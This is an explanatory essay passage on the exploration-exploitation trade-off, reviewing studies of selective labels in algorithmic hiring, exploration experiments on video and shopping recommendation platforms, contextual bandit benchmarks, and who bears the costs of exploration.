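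A firm sees hiring outcomes only for the applicants it interviews. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes this as a problem of "selective labels". For example, a firm might interview 100 applicants from familiar colleges and hire ten, but interview only five from unfamiliar colleges and hire none. A model fitted to these records would put the second group's chance of being hired near zero. Yet if both groups were equally good, five interviews would still produce no hires 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). If the firm then stops interviewing that group, it will collect no new data to correct the estimate.

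Researchers have three main ways round the problem:

- A platform can assign users to different recommendation rules at random and compare what happens. This gives the most direct evidence, but few employers or hospitals can do it.
- Researchers can take a dataset in which they know the right answer for every case, and replay it to a learner that sees only the result of its own choice.
- Where chance decides who handles a case, researchers can compare strict and lenient decision-makers. The lenient ones try options that the strict ones would have rejected.

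### Live experiments on recommendation feeds

The newest platform trials suggest that unfamiliar items can hold people's interest if the system chooses them well. Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Waste to Discovery*, describe a method that had run for over six months in the feed of Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. They say the usual remedy, promoting content the system has rarely shown, often backfires. Their method instead collects items that scored well over the past 30 days but never reached the user's screen, and makes them candidates for recommendation again.

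In randomised tests, the number of categories that users discovered rose by 3.47 per cent, and the number of videos they watched to the end rose by 2.62 per cent. Total video views rose by 0.36 per cent, which could be due to chance. This method gives items the system already rates highly another opportunity to be shown, but it does little for a good item with a mistakenly low score.

Temporarily interrupting the system's usual recommendations can expose users to such items. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment with a short campaign and interprets the campaign as forced exploration. Users' responses during the campaign appear to have changed what the system showed them afterwards, and engagement rose.

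To test this reading, the researchers divided users into five groups by how much celebrity content their feeds already contained. The later share of celebrity content rose most for users in the middle of this range. It hardly changed for those who already saw the most (−0.05 per cent), and rose by only 0.62 per cent for those who saw the least. A campaign that only reminded people of celebrities should have affected all five groups alike. The effect on users who saw the least may have been small because the system had been right to show most of them little celebrity content, so their feeds had narrowed harmlessly.

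Tests that divide only the users can't measure how exploration affects the catalogue. If the exploring group reveals that a new video is popular, the system starts recommending it to the control group too. Both groups then benefit, so the comparison shows no gain.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, prevented this leak on one of the largest short-video platforms by dividing the videos as well as the users. Users in each group could see only that group's videos, and the researchers often put all of a creator's videos in the same group. They matched each group's share of videos to its share of users, for example 5 per cent of each, because 5 per cent of users would barely affect the full catalogue.

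The control group used the platform's normal system, which did not explore deliberately. In the other group, the system reserved some places for new or little-watched videos and filled the rest as usual. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it no longer qualified for the reserved places, and Su and colleagues counted only the responses that came later. The table shows how many more videos reached each level in the exploring group.

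| Positive responses after the help ended | Period | Increase in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

The normal system had therefore been missing videos that could become extremely popular, and three months of ordinary use did not correct this. But changes in creators' output may explain some of the increase. Su and colleagues found that the gap in the seven-day counts widened over time because creators in the exploring group began to produce more videos that caught on. The counts also don't show how many views the new successes took from other videos.

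Su and colleagues tested whether viewers benefit from a larger catalogue by shrinking it. For four weeks, they hid a different random selection of videos from each user in one group, adding other candidates so that the ranking stage had as many to choose from as before. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew with the share of hidden videos and with time. They infer that enlarging the catalogue would help, although they expect the benefit to level off at some size. The inference is plausible but indirect, since hiding videos at random also removes established favourites, whereas exploration mostly adds new videos.

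In a third test, Su and colleagues replaced each video's predicted score with a random draw from its plausible scores, as in Thompson sampling. The test ran for six weeks with 0.3 per cent of traffic in each group. Positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2 to 2.6 per cent, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. A group this small could hardly have changed the shared catalogue, so the gain probably came from what these users saw. Su and colleagues suggest that the users found new interests and liked fresh videos. They cite an earlier study by Chen and colleagues that examined this direct effect on users' interests.

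*The Price of Isolation* (2026) measures the effect of dividing the catalogue by varying the number of creators whose content viewers could see. One group, with 10 per cent of viewers, had access to 70 per cent of creators, and another group of the same size had access to 10 per cent. Over two months, viewers with the smaller catalogue engaged less with exploratory content. Completed views fell the most, while brief views hardly changed, and the losses were larger in a group with access to 2 per cent of creators. Su and colleagues' comparison remains fair because both of their groups had equally small catalogues, but the gain from exploration could differ with the full catalogue.

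### Choosing whom to interview

Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95 per cent of applicants on the basis of their résumés, and about 90 per cent of interviews did not lead to a hire. The researchers compared the recruiters' choices with those of two algorithms:

- A supervised model predicted each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and chose those with the highest predictions. It learned from later results but, like the greedy rule, placed no value on learning when it chose.
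- An optimistic model added an upper-confidence bonus, which was larger for applicants whose characteristics were unusual in the training data.

Both models started from the same interviews in 2016 and 2017, then chose among applicants from January 2018 to April 2019. Each selected as many people as the recruiters had.

| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Optimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
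| Women's share | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hires per 100 interviews | 10 | 32 (estimated) | 27 (estimated) |

The first two rows need no estimate of missing outcomes, because the company recorded every applicant's characteristics. For the third, Li and colleagues had to infer how applicants would have done in interviews they never had. They used the results of similar applicants whom the recruiters did interview, and estimated the number of hires as

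Σ (1 if hired, 0 if not) / (probability that recruiters interview a similar applicant)

The sum includes only applicants whom both the algorithm and the recruiters chose. If recruiters interviewed one in ten applicants of a certain type, each one they interviewed counts ten times. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few people when recruiters rarely interviewed the kind of applicant the algorithm prefers.

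The method requires every applicant the algorithm chooses to have had some chance of an interview. It also assumes that recruiters didn't use helpful information missing from the data. Li and colleagues could check the second assumption because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Recruiters at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50 per cent more applicants than those at the 25th. If recruiters were using such information, the applicants strict recruiters chose should have done better in interviews than those lenient recruiters chose, but they did not.

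Directly observed hiring outcomes support the main comparison. The researchers ranked the interviewed applicants with each model and looked at the top half of each ranking. The company hired 10.7 per cent of those whom only the optimistic model placed in the top half, and 8.2 per cent of those whom only the supervised model placed there. The applicants favoured only by the optimistic model were thus at least roughly as likely to be hired.

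Another test covered only applicants who got an interview because they had a lenient recruiter. Those the optimistic model scored highly had a hiring rate of 8.5 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent for those it gave low scores. The standard errors are 2.6 and 1.2 percentage points, so this difference alone is weak evidence.

All these figures measure success by the company's own hiring decisions, which may be biased. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 workers, and among them found no sign that recruiters were passing over likely hires to find better employees.

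The study is less informative about whether exploration corrected mistaken beliefs. Li and colleagues saw no evidence that either model learned during the 16 months, but they could update a model only with people the recruiters had also interviewed. If the optimistic model chose 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned only from those five. It then remained uncertain about theatre graduates and kept giving them a large bonus. A model in real use could have learned from all 50, so it might have stopped exploring sooner.

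Li and colleagues therefore simulated a change in which the success rate of Black applicants rose until every one of them would be hired. The optimistic model soon selected almost only Black applicants. The supervised model eventually caught up, but much more slowly because it had selected so few Black applicants. Its lock-in was temporary in this simulation, though a smaller improvement might have taken longer to detect.

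Li and colleagues also tested a quota, which made the supervised model choose people from each group in proportion to their share of applicants. Its estimated yield was only about ten hires per 100 interviews. They think this is because the quota fixed how many people to choose from each group in every batch of 100 applicants, regardless of how strong the candidates were. The optimistic model could vary the number. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the optimistic model's data, the Black and Hispanic share of the people it chose fell from 24 to 14 per cent, still above the recruiters' figure.

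### Where unplanned variation is enough

Much of the evidence for greedy rules comes from replayed datasets. In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) tested learners on more than 500 public datasets, including medical records, gene data and text. Each learner saw a case, chose an answer and found out only how good that answer was. The researchers knew all the correct answers, so they could score every choice.

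The best method overall was an optimistic rule called RegCB, and the greedy rule was a surprisingly close second. The table covers 330 datasets that Bietti and colleagues had not used to choose settings. For each rival, it gives the number of datasets on which the greedy rule did significantly better minus the number on which it did significantly worse.

| Rival method | Right answer scores −1, wrong 0 | Right answer scores 0, wrong 1 |
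|---|---|---|
| Optimistic rule (RegCB) | −7 | −64 |
| Choice among a varied set of policies (Cover-NU) | +10 | −17 |
| Models trained on random resamples (Bag-greedy) | +50 | +36 |
| Random choices at a constant rate | +54 | +52 |

Lower scores are better in both columns, which differ only in how the researchers encoded the same losses. The encoding greatly affected how the greedy rule compared with the optimistic one. Bastani and colleagues' summary of the study is more favorable to the greedy rule than the results in the table are.

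Bietti and colleagues suggest that the greedy rule does well because varied cases lead it to try different answers, as in the theorems about varied contexts. Small random changes from step-by-step learning may add more exploration. The greedy rule was often the best choice on easy datasets, but it could perform poorly on small ones, where Cover-NU explored better from the start.

Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm, Greedy-First, that explores deliberately only when this natural variation is too small. It starts with no deliberate exploration and regularly tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. If one treatment has gone to too narrow a range of patients, the test fails and the algorithm switches to a standard exploring rule. In their simulations, the greedy rule could do badly when patients did not vary enough, while Greedy-First still beat the standard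 exploring rules. These results come from synthetic data and existing datasets, not from patients treated using the algorithm.

Replayed datasets also leave out some of the hardest features of real systems. Bietti and colleagues shuffled the cases and kept the set of possible answers fixed, so nothing changed over time and no new options appeared. A video platform constantly receives new videos that have no results yet. This difference can explain why the greedy rule does well in the replays while Su and colleagues' platform missed so many good videos. Varied users can correct a poor estimate of a video only if the system shows it to some of them, and a new video may never score high enough to be shown to anyone.

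A greedy rule also produces logs that are poor for judging other policies. Bietti and colleagues used each method's log to estimate how well completely random choices would have done. Logs from the greedy and optimistic rules gave poor estimates because those rules focus on a few promising actions. Logs from the rule that made a constant share of its choices at random gave good estimates, though those random choices reduced the rule's own performance.

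Disagreements between recruiters are a similar hidden resource in hiring. If the company replaced all its recruiters with one fixed algorithm, no applicant would get an interview through the luck of having a lenient recruiter. Researchers could no longer use such interviews to check whether the algorithm was rejecting good people.

### Who bears the cost

A large platform can spread the losses from exploration across so many users that few notice them. *Online Matching* (2023) describes an experiment in which Google's engineers divided roughly ten million new videos into ten parts and used 6 per cent of user traffic to explore one of them. Overall engagement fell by 0.05 per cent. An earlier set-up that used only 2 per cent of traffic had reduced engagement much more.

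Some users can lose much more than the average user does. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) defines "exploration saturation" as the point beyond which more exploration no longer helps a user, and treats that point as different for each person. Showing everyone the same amount of novelty could therefore help some people while driving others away. Exploration also means that viewers sit through a few dull videos, while much of the benefit goes to creators and later viewers.

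In hiring, Li and colleagues' estimates imply that the company would make about five fewer hires per 100 interviews with the optimistic model than with the supervised one, although both would do far better than its recruiters. Because the number of interviews is fixed, exploration gives some applicants interviews that others would have received. The Asian share of those selected falls from 57 per cent under the recruiters to 43 per cent under the optimistic model.

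The conflict between exploring and giving each patient the best-looking treatment is sharpest in medicine, because a patient who receives a treatment that looks inferior bears the risk, while later patients benefit from what doctors learn. Bastani and colleagues note that giving such a treatment may be unethical, which is a strong reason to rely on natural variation where it is sufficient. But avoiding every trial can also harm patients if doctors have wrongly dropped the better of two drugs.
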